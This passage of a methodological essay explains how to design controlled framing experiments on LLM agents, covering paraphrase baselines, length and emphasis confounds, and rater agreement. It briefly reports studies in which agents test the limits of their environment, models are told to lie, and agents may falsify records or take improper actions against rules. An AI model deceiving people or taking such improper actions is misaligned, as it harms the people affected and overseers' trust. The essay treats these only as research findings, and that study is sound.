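The experiment was also limited to two small models. The cases were hard enough that five of the seven other cheap models Arslan tried flagged problems at fewer than 5% of links, too few to study. Arslan planned a placebo check but didn't run it, and has prepared but not yet run a registered test of the individual-collective gap. A run counts as escalated when any one of six agents speaks up, so the outcome can hide changes in how individual agents behave.

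### Wordings as a sample

Arslan's confidence intervals for the average responsibility gap are fairly narrow, from 1.9 to 5.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 4.0 to 7.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These intervals cover the uncertainty about how the models respond to these three texts, but not about how they would respond to a fourth.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. An experimenter testing whether people remember concrete words better than abstract ones has to pick some words of each kind, and any difference in memory may come from the particular words picked. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised researchers who drew conclusions about language in general from analyses that treated their chosen words as if no others existed. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In statistics, a fixed effect is a factor whose tested levels are the only ones of interest. Raaijmakers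 and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say the critique had a profound effect on how researchers analyse studies of language and memory.

Ignoring the problem can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often the standard tests produce false positives. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times what it should have been. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five very different people in one condition with five in another, yet many do much the same with their stimuli. A framing study with one wording per condition is like a study with one person per condition.

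The reason that extra runs don't solve this is visible in the formula for the standard error of an average effect over several wordings:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Wn}$$

Here $W$ is the number of wordings and $n$ the number of cases tested with each. The true effect varies between wordings with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and results vary between cases with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Testing more cases shrinks only the right-hand term. With one wording, even a million invoices would leave the left-hand term unchanged, and the experimenter couldn't estimate it.

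A simple way to include the variation between wordings is to treat Arslan's three gaps as three observations and calculate an ordinary 95% interval for their mean. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the gaps of 9.3, 0.8 and 1.4 have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 4.74. Three observations leave two degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier from the t distribution is 4.30:

$$3.8 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{4.74}{\sqrt{3}} = 3.8 \pm 11.8$$

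For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mean is 5.9 and the standard deviation 3.45, so

$$5.9 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{3.45}{\sqrt{3}} = 5.9 \pm 8.6$$

The intervals run from about −8 to 16 and from about −3 to 14. Both include zero, unlike Arslan's own.

Much of this width comes from having so few wordings. Ten wordings with the same mean and spread would give 3.8 ± 3.4 and 5.9 ± 2.5, and both intervals would exclude zero. Three wordings can be enough if their results agree, as they do for the documentation gaps, where the same calculation gives −4.5 ± 2.4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and −4.6 ± 4.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The unexplained effect in the control is therefore better established across wordings than the effect of responsibility.

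These intervals are illustrations and shouldn't be quoted as findings. The calculation assumes that the wordings were drawn at random from a larger set, but Arslan chose them. A mixed model, which estimates variation between wordings and between cases together, makes the same assumption. Psychologists often break it too, as Schuurman (2011) notes in seminar slides. Nobody has a list of all the ways to tell an agent that it alone is responsible, so it isn't clear what the larger set would be. The t distribution also assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only three numbers. GPT-4.1 Mini's gaps, two near 1 and one above 9, look more as if they came from two kinds of wording than from one kind with random variation.

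Arslan's data therefore support only the conclusion that, averaged over these three texts, individual responsibility improved the agents' ability to tell faulty cases from clean ones by about 4 to 6 points. The effect under other texts is uncertain, particularly for GPT-4.1 Mini.

### How far a harmless paraphrase moves the answer

Arslan reworded the framing, but an experimenter can also reword the control to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when nothing of interest has changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Compared to What?* for any experiment that edits one detail of a prompt and counts the changes in the output.

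One study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender words changed a small DeepSeek-R1 model's answer in 14.9% of cases. When another model reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender unchanged, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference between the two rates was well within chance. Without the paraphrases, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model often bases its diagnosis on gender. In a larger DeepSeek model, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small difference that was statistically significant at the conventional threshold.

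The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about the same size. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens (words and word fragments) and in 14% when it altered 60%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless next to a thorough paraphrase. The effect of a longer edit would be exaggerated if the paraphrase changed only one word.

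To match the sizes, they counted the tokens that the edit under study changed in each prompt and asked the paraphrasing model to change the same proportion. After each attempt, they gave the model the measured proportion and had it try again, up to 50 times, until it came within half a percentage point of the target. If it never did, they kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target. For one patient's message, the target was a single token, and the paraphrase changed a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one. The matching worked in 97.5% of cases where the edit changed at most 5% of the tokens, but in only 22% of cases where it changed more than 20%.

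The statistical test then works case by case. For each prompt, it takes the difference

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $p_i$ is the original, $p_i'$ the version with the edit under study, $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ a measure of how far apart the model's answers to two prompts are. If the edit has no more effect than a paraphrase, these differences average zero or less, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the average is reliably above zero. Some cases are so finely balanced that any edit changes the answer. In those, both distances are large and cancel out, so they don't count as evidence for the edit.

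Yang and colleagues prefer to calculate $d$ from the probabilities the model gives each answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer remains "yes" and a count of changed answers misses the shift. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and they mean little for an agent that takes several steps before it decides whether to send an alert. In an invoice experiment, researchers would have to estimate the probability of an alert by running each invoice many times.

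One study applied the method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases that an earlier study had used to argue that models are sensitive to gender and writing style. Combining four edits, three triage questions, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple testing. All five were in the smaller model and involved a "colourful" rewrite with exclamations and words like "really". The gender edits had no significant effect in any test.

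Repeated runs of the original prompt are not a sufficient control, because they show how much a model's answers vary with a fixed prompt but little about how the model reacts to a new one. Yang and colleagues compared edited prompts with both repeated runs and paraphrases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase.

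The figure of 5 in 120 is less decisive than it sounds. The five measures all describe the same answers, so the 120 tests are far from independent. A hundred cases is also a small sample, and three of the measures lose power when nearly all the answers are the same, as they were for one of the questions. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means only that they couldn't distinguish the edit from a paraphrase.

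The method can detect real effects. After a gender swap, the smaller Llama model changed its answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases. In a more demanding test, two Qwen models guessed the profession from 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly statistically significant bias, but rarely changed the guess. In the larger model, the share of guesses that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the gender swap than after the paraphrase.

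A regression that took the direction of each change into account exposed the bias clearly, and direction is important for framing studies too. Suppose a paraphrase of prompt A changes the outcome for 14 invoices in 100, with seven gaining an alert and seven losing one. Prompt B changes the outcome for 15, and all 15 gain an alert. The counts of changed outcomes are almost the same, but the number of alerts rises by 15 under B and stays the same under the paraphrase. An experimenter who predicts more alerts should compare the net changes, and use the count of changed outcomes only to judge how unstable the agent is.

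Matching the size of the edit would also be hard for the invoice prompts. Turning A into B takes 15 word changes, which is 214% of A's seven words. A paraphrase of that size would have to describe a tool in roughly 17 words without adding any ideas. It might be easier to put A and B inside a longer system prompt and create the baseline by rewording about 15 words of the surrounding instructions.

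### Rewording a description of freedom

The prompts in *Read and Ignore*, the study of self-directed agents in public services, are closer to an agency framing than a patient's gender is. To see how far the results depended on the exact wording, the researchers wrote two alternatives each for "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." The alternatives to the first were "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do." They tested all four alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models, in four scenarios with ten runs for each combination.

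Some rates changed greatly with the wording. In the education scenario, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original freedom prompt, none under one alternative and all under the other. In the city government scenario, Llama produced a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 100% and 80% under the alternatives. Attempts to test the limits of the environment were especially unstable. In a separate trial in an almost empty file system, one model went from about three such turns per run to almost none.

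The type of outcome stayed the same. In all 16 combinations, the files Llama wrote were boilerplate with no real content, and none contradicted the records in the scenario. Qwen wrote no boilerplate, and what it wrote generally agreed with the records. The researchers conclude that claims about the type of outcome hold across wordings, but each model's rates depend on the exact prompt.

The conclusion about types seems fair, though the types are broad, and Llama's share of boilerplate runs still ranged from 10% to 60%. Another check in the same paper casts doubt on the conclusion about rates. The researchers repeated the original freedom prompt in the city government scenario with the same 15 random seeds, and Llama's production rate rose from 53% to 100%. Its most common outcome also changed, from writing nothing to writing boilerplate. The rise to 80% or 100% under the new wordings was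 therefore no larger than the rise from rerunning the old one, and may have been due to chance or a change in how the provider ran the model, for example, rather than the wording.

The swing in how often Qwen asked for an instruction is harder to dismiss, but ten runs per combination give only rough rates. A behaviour that occurs in a quarter of all runs will not appear in a set of ten about 6% of the time. To measure the effect of rewording, an experimenter needs to rerun the original prompt alongside the alternatives, ideally in random order on the same days.

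### Whether two texts mean the same

All of these methods need paraphrases that keep the meaning, which are hard to write even when the topic is simple. A patient in MedPerturb complains of aching arms after sneezing and asks whether to worry. To match a very heavy edit, the paraphrasing model produced a version more than three times as long, adding that the pain is not a sharp stab and asking whether the matter is urgent. These additions could affect the answer to one of the triage questions, which was whether the patient should see a doctor.

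If a paraphrase of the control text changes its meaning, the baseline includes a real effect of that change, and the framing needs a larger effect to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. A paraphrase that weakens the framing instead shrinks the measured effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the original result depended on a lucky choice of words.

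Small changes in wording can matter a great deal when a sentence takes something for granted. In another part of Arslan's study, a separate model read the agents' reports and had to name the link at fault. An early version of its prompt stated that a defect had been introduced. In clean runs where no agent had flagged anything, the model still alleged a defect in 62.3% of cases for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other. Arslan then changed the prompt to say that there might or might not be a defect, and the model alleged none in 7,996 such runs. Someone in a hurry could easily miss the difference between "find where the defect entered" and "find out whether a defect entered, and where".

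A similar doubt applies to "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do", which the researchers regarded as equivalent. In terms of the six ideas in the invoice example, the first hints at interests of the agent's own because it refers to what the agent would like, while the second is closer to permission because it refers to who decides.

Independent raters can check the wordings before the experiment runs. For the invoice prompts, they would read pairs of texts without knowing the hypothesis or which text belongs to which condition. They would judge separately whether the two texts give the agent the same permission, duty and exposure to blame, and then whether one sounds more urgent or suggests that errors are more common. The experimenter would decide in advance how much agreement a pair needs, and discard or rewrite pairs that fall short.

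Raw agreement between raters is misleading when most pairs get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 40 pairs, agree on 34 of them (85%), and each say "same duty" for 32 (80%). By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. That is moderate agreement, and a good deal less reassuring than 85%.

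The questions put to raters also need care. Arslan had one person check a sample of the supply-chain cases against criteria fixed beforehand, and only 70% passed as unambiguous, short of the 90% target. The question mixed two judgements, whether the case stated its facts clearly and whether the defect mattered. When these were asked separately on a second sample, all the cases stated their facts clearly, but whether the defect mattered was arguable in half of them. With a single rater, Arslan couldn't measure agreement between raters. In *Read and Ignore*, where practitioners rated what the agents had done, pairs of human raters had a kappa of only 0.36 on how substantive a run's output was. Ratings of how much responsibility a sentence conveys could easily be just as unreliable.

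Raters can report only what a text means to people. If they judge two wordings equivalent but the agent sends more alerts under one, the wordings are still versions of the same framing, and the experimenter should report the difference as variation between wordings. If they find that one wording also warns the agent not to rely on its colleagues, as Arslan's wording 1 arguably does, the experimenter should treat it as a separate condition and not average it with the rest.

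## Prompt length, position and emphasis

Paraphrasing a framing can show whether a result depends on particular words, but it can't remove a feature that every version shares. Responsibility framings tend to be longer and more forceful than the prompts experimenters compare them with, and they often mention mistakes or blame when the other prompts don't. Any of these differences could change the number of invoice alerts, even if describing the agent as responsible had no effect.

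### How each property could change behaviour

Length is the number of tokens in the prompt. The model divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, calculates the share that goes to a useful piece of text as

$$a = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{v_1} + e^{v_2} + \dots + e^{v_n}}$$

The exponents are attention scores, $u$ for the useful text and $v_1$ to $v_n$ for the other tokens. Each added token makes the denominator larger, so a longer prompt could leave less attention for the line about when to send an alert, although tokens with low scores add very little. In Liu's tests, a small Qwen model found a four-digit code with at least 96% accuracy in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When similar statements filled the same space, some of them giving a rival code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. A framing usually adds only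 about a dozen words, so length alone is unlikely to explain the effect of one sentence, but it is a more serious concern for role descriptions that run to several pages.

Position matters because in most language models a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A framing can therefore change how the model processes the invoice only if it comes before the invoice, though a later framing can still affect what follows it. Inserting a sentence also moves all the later instructions further along. These effects can be small. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one earlier reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, and found almost no correlation (−0.005) between the size of the replacement's effect and the reply's distance from the final request.

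Repeating a question can improve a model's accuracy even though it adds no information. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent seven popular models each question twice in a row. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. Padding the question to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy, so length alone does not explain the gain. The effect of repetition varies with the prompt and the model, so experimenters have no standard allowance to subtract for it. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised a Qwen model's average score by 3.09 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.67 under the default prompts. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that full repetition lowered a smaller Qwen model's score on the knowledge test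 MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%.

Typographic emphasis can change what a model does even when the words stay the same. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, capitalized the part of a text that contained the answer. In one Qwen model, this drew about 2 percentage points more attention to the answer, and accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the rest of the text was in lower case. Alternating capitals (aLtErNaTiNg) drew even more attention but made accuracy worse. The gain from ordinary capitals is less surprising because they marked the right answer.

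The effects of repetition and capitals both nearly vanished in models that reasoned before answering. An experimenter whose invoice agent reasons before answering can expect smaller effects of this kind. However, Dillitzer and colleagues tested only two such models on text, and neither study measured anything like a decision to raise an alarm.

Mentioning a topic in a prompt draws the model's attention to it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "salience control" for a prompt that makes some information more prominent while the input stays fixed, such as an instruction to look for evidence against a claim. A sentence that contains the word "mistake" may lead the invoice agent to look for mistakes, no matter who is described as responsible for them.

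### Five control texts for the invoice checker

Suppose the system prompt explains the job and has one slot for an extra sentence. The 16-word framing sentence is "You alone are responsible for every invoice you record, and you must answer for each mistake." Each control below leaves the slot empty or fills it with 16 other words.

| Control | Text in the slot | What it shares with the framing | What it adds |
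|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | None | Only the rest of the prompt | Nothing |
| Meaningless filler | "blank", 16 times | Length | A strange, regular pattern |
| Random natural text | The river rises in the hills and reaches the sea after passing through three small towns. | Length, ordinary grammar | A stray topic |
| Irrelevant description | You run on a server in a building with grey walls, a lift and a garden. | Length, grammar, being about the model | Facts about its surroundings |
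| Emphatic statement about another subject | You must always write every note in English, and you must never use any other language. | Length, grammar, addressing the model, forcefulness | A different duty |

The experimenter should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, because sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Putting every text at the same place in the prompt holds position constant.

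An empty slot gives the total effect of adding the framing sentence, with every property included.

The measured effect of prompt length depends heavily on the filler used to isolate it. On MMLU, one of Liu's small models scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% in a 4,096-token prompt padded with neutral text and 36.0% when the padding was blank space. Hiding the neutral text from the model's attention while keeping its positions gave 53.9%. The apparent loss from length therefore ranges from under 2 to 23 percentage points. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used blank space because it seemed the least distracting padding, and attributed the losses to length. Liu's comparison suggests that blank space may lower scores by itself. The full stops in the repetition experiment also added more than length, because they came with an instruction to ignore them.

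Random natural text looks more like a normal prompt, but a model may use its content in the answer. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model read several candidate solutions to a problem and then gave its own answer. As a control for length, the researchers swapped in solutions to other problems. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, but length alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. For a task involving invoices, a random passage containing prices or company names would be a poor choice.

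An irrelevant description used as a placeholder must have no bearing on the task. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The placeholder, of similar length, was an instruction to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. Considering both groups is fairly good advice for that task, so the placeholder could have had some of the reminder's effect.

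Adding a control prompt of unrelated text can overturn a result. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small French language model whose scores on English tests seemed to improve by 5 to 9 points when a block of French–English vocabulary preceded each question. Part of that gain came from a difference in the answer template. When the template was the same, the vocabulary raised scores by 2.33 points and a block of unrelated statements raised them by 2.60, so the remaining gain did not come from the vocabulary itself.

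The emphatic statement about another subject shares the most with the framing, so it is the best choice if the experimenter can run only one control besides the empty slot. Suppose the alert rate is 20% with an empty slot, 21% with filler, 20% with the river, 22% with the server, 27% with the rule about English and 32% with the framing. The alert rate with the framing is then 12 points higher than with an empty slot, but only 5 points higher than with the equally forceful rule about English. Those 5 points may still come from the framing's mention of invoices and mistakes, which none of the five controls includes.

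### What happened when researchers matched the length

Nyoma's search for signs of deception inside language models is a good example of a partial confound. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a measure called residual rank. It summarises how far a model's internal states spread beyond their eight strongest directions:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one direction, from strongest to weakest. For 20 geography facts, honest prompts scored 0.160 on average and prompts that told the model to lie in a role-play scored 0.238. The lie prompts were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with the repeated word "Note:" until the token counts matched. This raised the honest score to 0.179.

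The lie prompt still scored higher for every fact, and Nyoma concludes that the gap reflects deception rather than length. But the padding reduced the gap by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059. This reduction may understate the effect of length, because the padding repeated one word and so gave the model little variety to represent, whereas the role-play instructions were ordinary, varied prose.

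*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how far few-shot prompts, which include worked examples before the question, shifted the internal state of 12 models. The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer. Ovcharov then replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text produced 79% as large a shift as the real examples (0.252 compared with 0.319).

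The paper's abstract gives the share due to length as 40% to 79%, but the paper's figures for individual models run from about 11% to 79%, and only three of the 12 exceed 40%. The total shift hardly predicted whether examples improved a model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.20). The shift that remained after subtracting the random-text shift predicted it better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, or 0.50 without one influential model. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in syntax and predictability as well as meaning, so the control may capture more than length.

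In their conversation study, Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", which improved its final answers on some tasks. Because this also shortened the conversation, they ran a second version that repeated the word until it was as long as each original reply. Matching the length made almost no difference: across 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the length-matched version raised them by 0.068.

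This is good evidence that shortening wasn't the main cause. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for up to about half of the improvement. Li and colleagues matched word counts, not token counts, and they note that repeated filler is unusually regular text.

### Matching on length and adjusting for it

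Researchers who haven't matched their texts for length often try to correct for it afterwards with a regression. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, used both matching and regression. They had language models write case histories of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Each model wrote about every patient once with a diagram of the patient's psychological processes and typical patient statements, and again with only basic facts such as age and type of trauma. The histories averaged 753 words with the diagram and 682 without it. Another model judged whether each history showed features such as unhelpful coping strategies or a sense of current threat.

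Oren and colleagues matched histories on length by pairing those of the same patient across the two conditions that were closest in word count, typically 16 words apart. The standardised effect on coping strategies remained large, at 0.72, while the effect on threat fell from 0.27 to 0.03. They also ran a regression on all the histories, with the logarithm of the word count as a second predictor. In the regression, the effect on coping strategies kept 92% of its size and the effect on threat kept 35%.

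Matching and regression broadly agree here because histories of similar length existed in both conditions. Matching compares only those histories. Regression uses all of them, but assumes that extra words have the same effect in both conditions and that this effect follows the chosen curve. If the two conditions had no lengths in common, matching would find no pairs and the problem would be obvious, but regression could still produce an estimate by extrapolating.

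With a single pair of prompts, even extrapolation is impossible. Let $F$ be 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B, and let $L$ be the number of words. A has seven and B has 17, so $L = 7 + 10F$. A regression of the alert rate on both,

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_F F + \beta_L L,$$

then becomes

$$Y = (\beta_0 + 7\beta_L) + (\beta_F + 10\beta_L)F.$$

The data determine only the sum $\beta_F + 10\beta_L$, and testing more invoices wouldn't separate the two terms. Small differences in length within each condition would allow separate estimates, but imprecise ones. If framing predicts 99% of the variance in length, the standard error of the framing effect is ten times what it would be if framing and length were unrelated.

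Another difficulty with the clinical histories is that the treatment affected their word count. Oren and colleagues argue that the diagram made the models write more about threat, so removing the effect of length also removes part of the diagram's effect. This is plausible, though neither method can confirm it. In the invoice experiment, the length of the prompt is part of the treatment, and the experimenter should control it. The agent's reply comes after the treatment, and if an agent that believes it is responsible writes more and checks more as it does so, adjusting for the length of its reply would hide a real effect.

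### Crossing framing with length and emphasis

The solution is to vary the three separately. The framing sentence needs a counterpart that mentions the same things but makes someone else responsible, and both need a plain version. These four sentences all have 16 words:

| | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent responsible | You are responsible for the invoices that you record, and you will answer for any mistakes. | You alone are responsible for every invoice you record, and you must answer for each mistake. |
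| Finance responsible | Finance is responsible for the invoices that you record, and it will answer for any mistakes. | Finance alone is responsible for every invoice you record, and it must answer for each mistake. |

The experimenter uses each sentence alone and with the irrelevant server description added, which doubles the length, for a total of eight prompts. A ninth condition leaves the slot empty, because the finance sentences take responsibility away from the agent instead of leaving it unspecified. As with any framing study, several wordings of each sentence would be better than one.

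If only one explanation were true, the alert rates might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the rate with an empty slot is 20%.

| Explanation | Agent, plain | Agent, emphatic | Finance, plain | Finance, emphatic | Change when the server sentence is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | +5 |
| Mention of mistakes | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Emphasis on anything | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
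| Responsibility, plain or emphatic | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Responsibility, stronger when emphatic | 30% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 0 |

The finance sentences are especially useful for judging the effect of emphasis. If forceful language makes the agent more alert in general, the agent should send more alerts even when the sentence assigns responsibility to finance. If forceful language instead strengthens the stated responsibility, a forceful sentence that makes finance solely responsible should leave alerts unchanged or reduce them.

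Real results will probably be a mixture. Suppose the four rates are 32%, 44%, 22% and 28%, in the order of the table, and the extra sentence has no effect. Making the agent responsible adds 10 points in plain language and 16 in emphatic language. Emphasis adds 12 points when the agent is responsible and 6 when finance is. So about half of the effect of emphasis in the responsibility framing also appears when the agent is told that finance is responsible.

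Position can be added as another factor, but repeating the design with the slot after the invoice would double the number of prompts to 16. An experimenter with a limited budget might instead fix the slot's position and report it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) varied whether cues came early or late in a conversation and padded the rest to keep the lengths equal, but acknowledges that such padding doesn't reproduce natural dialogue.

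### Whether emphasis is part of responsibility

One could object that controlling for emphasis removes part of what the experimenter wanted to study, because people who hold someone responsible usually do so with some force. A manager who mentions in passing that an employee is responsible for the accounts has arguably not held the employee responsible in the way that a manager who gives a stern warning has. On this view, removing the emphasis also weakens the framing.

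The objection is right about some words. "You alone are responsible" is more forceful than "you are responsible", but it also changes the meaning by ruling out shared responsibility. "Must answer" states an obligation, where "will answer" could be a prediction. The emphatic wording in Arslan's experiment also changed both force and meaning. An experimenter who changes these words is changing the amount or kind of responsibility, and should describe the result as an effect of that change.

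"You are RESPONSIBLE for the invoices that you record" assigns the same duty as the lower-case version, and so does saying the sentence twice. An experimenter could therefore split emphasis into two factors, one that changes what the sentence claims, such as adding "alone" or "must", and one that changes only how it looks or how often it appears. If capitals by themselves produce as many extra alerts as "alone" and "must", the wording of the responsibility probably isn't causing them.

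Even if forceful wording is part of holding someone responsible, the experimenter still has to show that it changes the agent's behavior because it conveys responsibility. If a stern rule about writing notes in English produces just as many extra alerts as a stern statement of responsibility, the agent is responding to the sternness, and a company could get the same alerts without telling the agent that it is responsible for anything.

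## Ethical instructions inside descriptions of agency

The stern rule about writing notes in English has no moral content, so it can't show whether an agent reacts to morality. Descriptions of a model as an agent can easily include moral content, since people who write about making one's own choices tend to write about making good ones. If that content changes behaviour by itself, an experimenter may mistake the effect of an ethical instruction for the effect of describing the model as an agent.

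### Agency sentences that double as instructions

These invented sentences all present the invoice checker as an agent that decides for itself. Each also carries one kind of ethical content.

| Ethical content | Sentence | What the agent could take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | You act on your own and do what is right. | Put doing right above finishing the job |
| Victims | You make decisions that can cost small suppliers their business. | Protect the suppliers |
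| Duty to report | You think for yourself and speak up about problems. | Send an alert |
| Permission to refuse | You choose your own actions and may turn down any task. | Refusing is acceptable |
| Good character | You are an independent agent of great integrity. | Behave as an honest person would |

How much each sentence biases the results depends on the outcome being measured. The duty to report causes the most bias in this experiment, because the experimenter counts alerts and the sentence is almost an instruction to send them. Permission to refuse would cause as much bias in a study that counts refusals. The sentence about suppliers might reduce alerts, since an alert could delay a payment that a small firm needs.

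Praise for a model's integrity may work like an instruction even though it contains no order, because a model that has learned from human writing how people of integrity behave doesn't need a separate instruction to report a fraud.

### "Scaffolded agency" in nine models

*Presume Competence* reports the largest effect of this kind. It tested identity framings on nine models from nine organisations and collected 5,870 responses. In ethically gray-zone scenarios, the "scaffolded agency" framing cut compliance from 47.0% to 13.0%. It also cut hallucinations from 6.0% to 0.4% and made the models harder to talk out of their safety rules. Describing the model as a tool gave the worst results on all three measures.

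The paper gives the size of the gray-zone effect as Cohen's *h*, a measure for comparing two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.470} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.130} = 0.773$$

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

The paper is an April 2026 preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. It lists two affiliations. One is The Signal Front, which grew out of an online community for discussing AI consciousness. In a note recruiting board members, the group describes itself as a collective of researchers and advocates, and one of its aims is to campaign for laws that take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. The other affiliation is "Anthropic AI", with no explanation of what part the company played, if any. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but a group with these aims would probably welcome the finding that models behave better when people treat them as agents,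 which is a good reason to want an independent replication.

The harder problem is that the abstract doesn't say what "scaffolded agency" consists of, though the name suggests that the prompt supports the model's choices in some way. If the prompt permits the model to refuse, that permission alone could explain lower compliance in gray-zone scenarios. If it invites the model to admit when it doesn't know, that would reduce hallucinations even without a described identity. A prompt with three useful instructions would improve results on all three tests, so the improvements need not have a common cause.

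The paper checks that scaffolded agency doesn't impair routine tasks, which helps address the suspicion that the models had become more cautious about everything. The check doesn't separate the effect of agency from that of ethical instructions, because a model instructed to refuse harmful requests would also continue to carry out harmless ones.

It is also unclear how much each framing contributed to the gap. If the 47.0% belongs to the tool framing, some of the 34 points may come from the tool prompt making models more compliant, and a condition with no description of the model would show how much. Missing data may also be a problem. Two models refused certain conditions, which they described as harmful, and those conditions produced the worst results. If the averages for those conditions leave out the two models, they cover a different set of models from the other averages. If those two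 models are also more careful than the rest, leaving them out would make the gap look bigger than it is.

### Why rewording leaves the ethics in place

*Presume Competence* also tests a paraphrased version of its prompts that shares only 7% to 21% of its tokens with the original. All the effects appeared again, and the paper concludes that models respond to "semantic content rather than specific token patterns". That conclusion is reasonable, and the control is a strength, given how much Arslan's results depended on one wording. But ethical content is also semantic content, so the control doesn't show whether the effects came from the ethical instructions or the description of agency.

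Here are two invented prompts:

- You make your own choices. Refuse requests that would hurt people.
- Decisions are up to you. Decline tasks likely to harm people.

The two descriptions together contain 19 different words and share two, "you" and "people", so the overlap is about 11%. Both describe an agent that chooses and include an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Similar results from the two would show that the exact words matter little, but the instruction to refuse could still account for the whole effect. An experimenter can learn more by deleting a sentence than by rewording both descriptions.

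### Coding a prompt clause by clause

Before deleting anything from the prompt, the experimenter has to know what it contains. One way to find out is to split it into clauses and mark each for agency or responsibility, ethics, permission, honesty and anything else that could affect the outcome.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the exact text of their prompts in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They put agents into simulated dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Each agent had three proper tools and three improper ones. In one scenario, it could report a security breach to the regulator or falsify the records. A run counted as misaligned if it ended with the final improper action. In one set of tests, on Qwen3-235B, they used a baseline prompt that told the agent to put a company's interests first even if this meant getting around restrictions. They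 then added either a notice about liability or a short ethical text.

| Added text | Clause, in brief | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent liable | The agent bears full responsibility for its decisions | Responsibility |
| | Violations, errors and harm count against it | Blame, with a mention of violations |
| | Audits, lost privileges or termination may follow | Threat |
| User liable | The model is an assistive tool | Denial of agency |
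| | Final authority and responsibility lie with the user | Less permission, less responsibility |
| | The model carries out the user's instructions | Duty to obey |
| Rule-based ethics | Follow the rules whatever the outcome | Ethics |
| | No exceptions for convenience | Permission withdrawn |
| Utilitarian ethics | Maximise overall welfare | Ethics |
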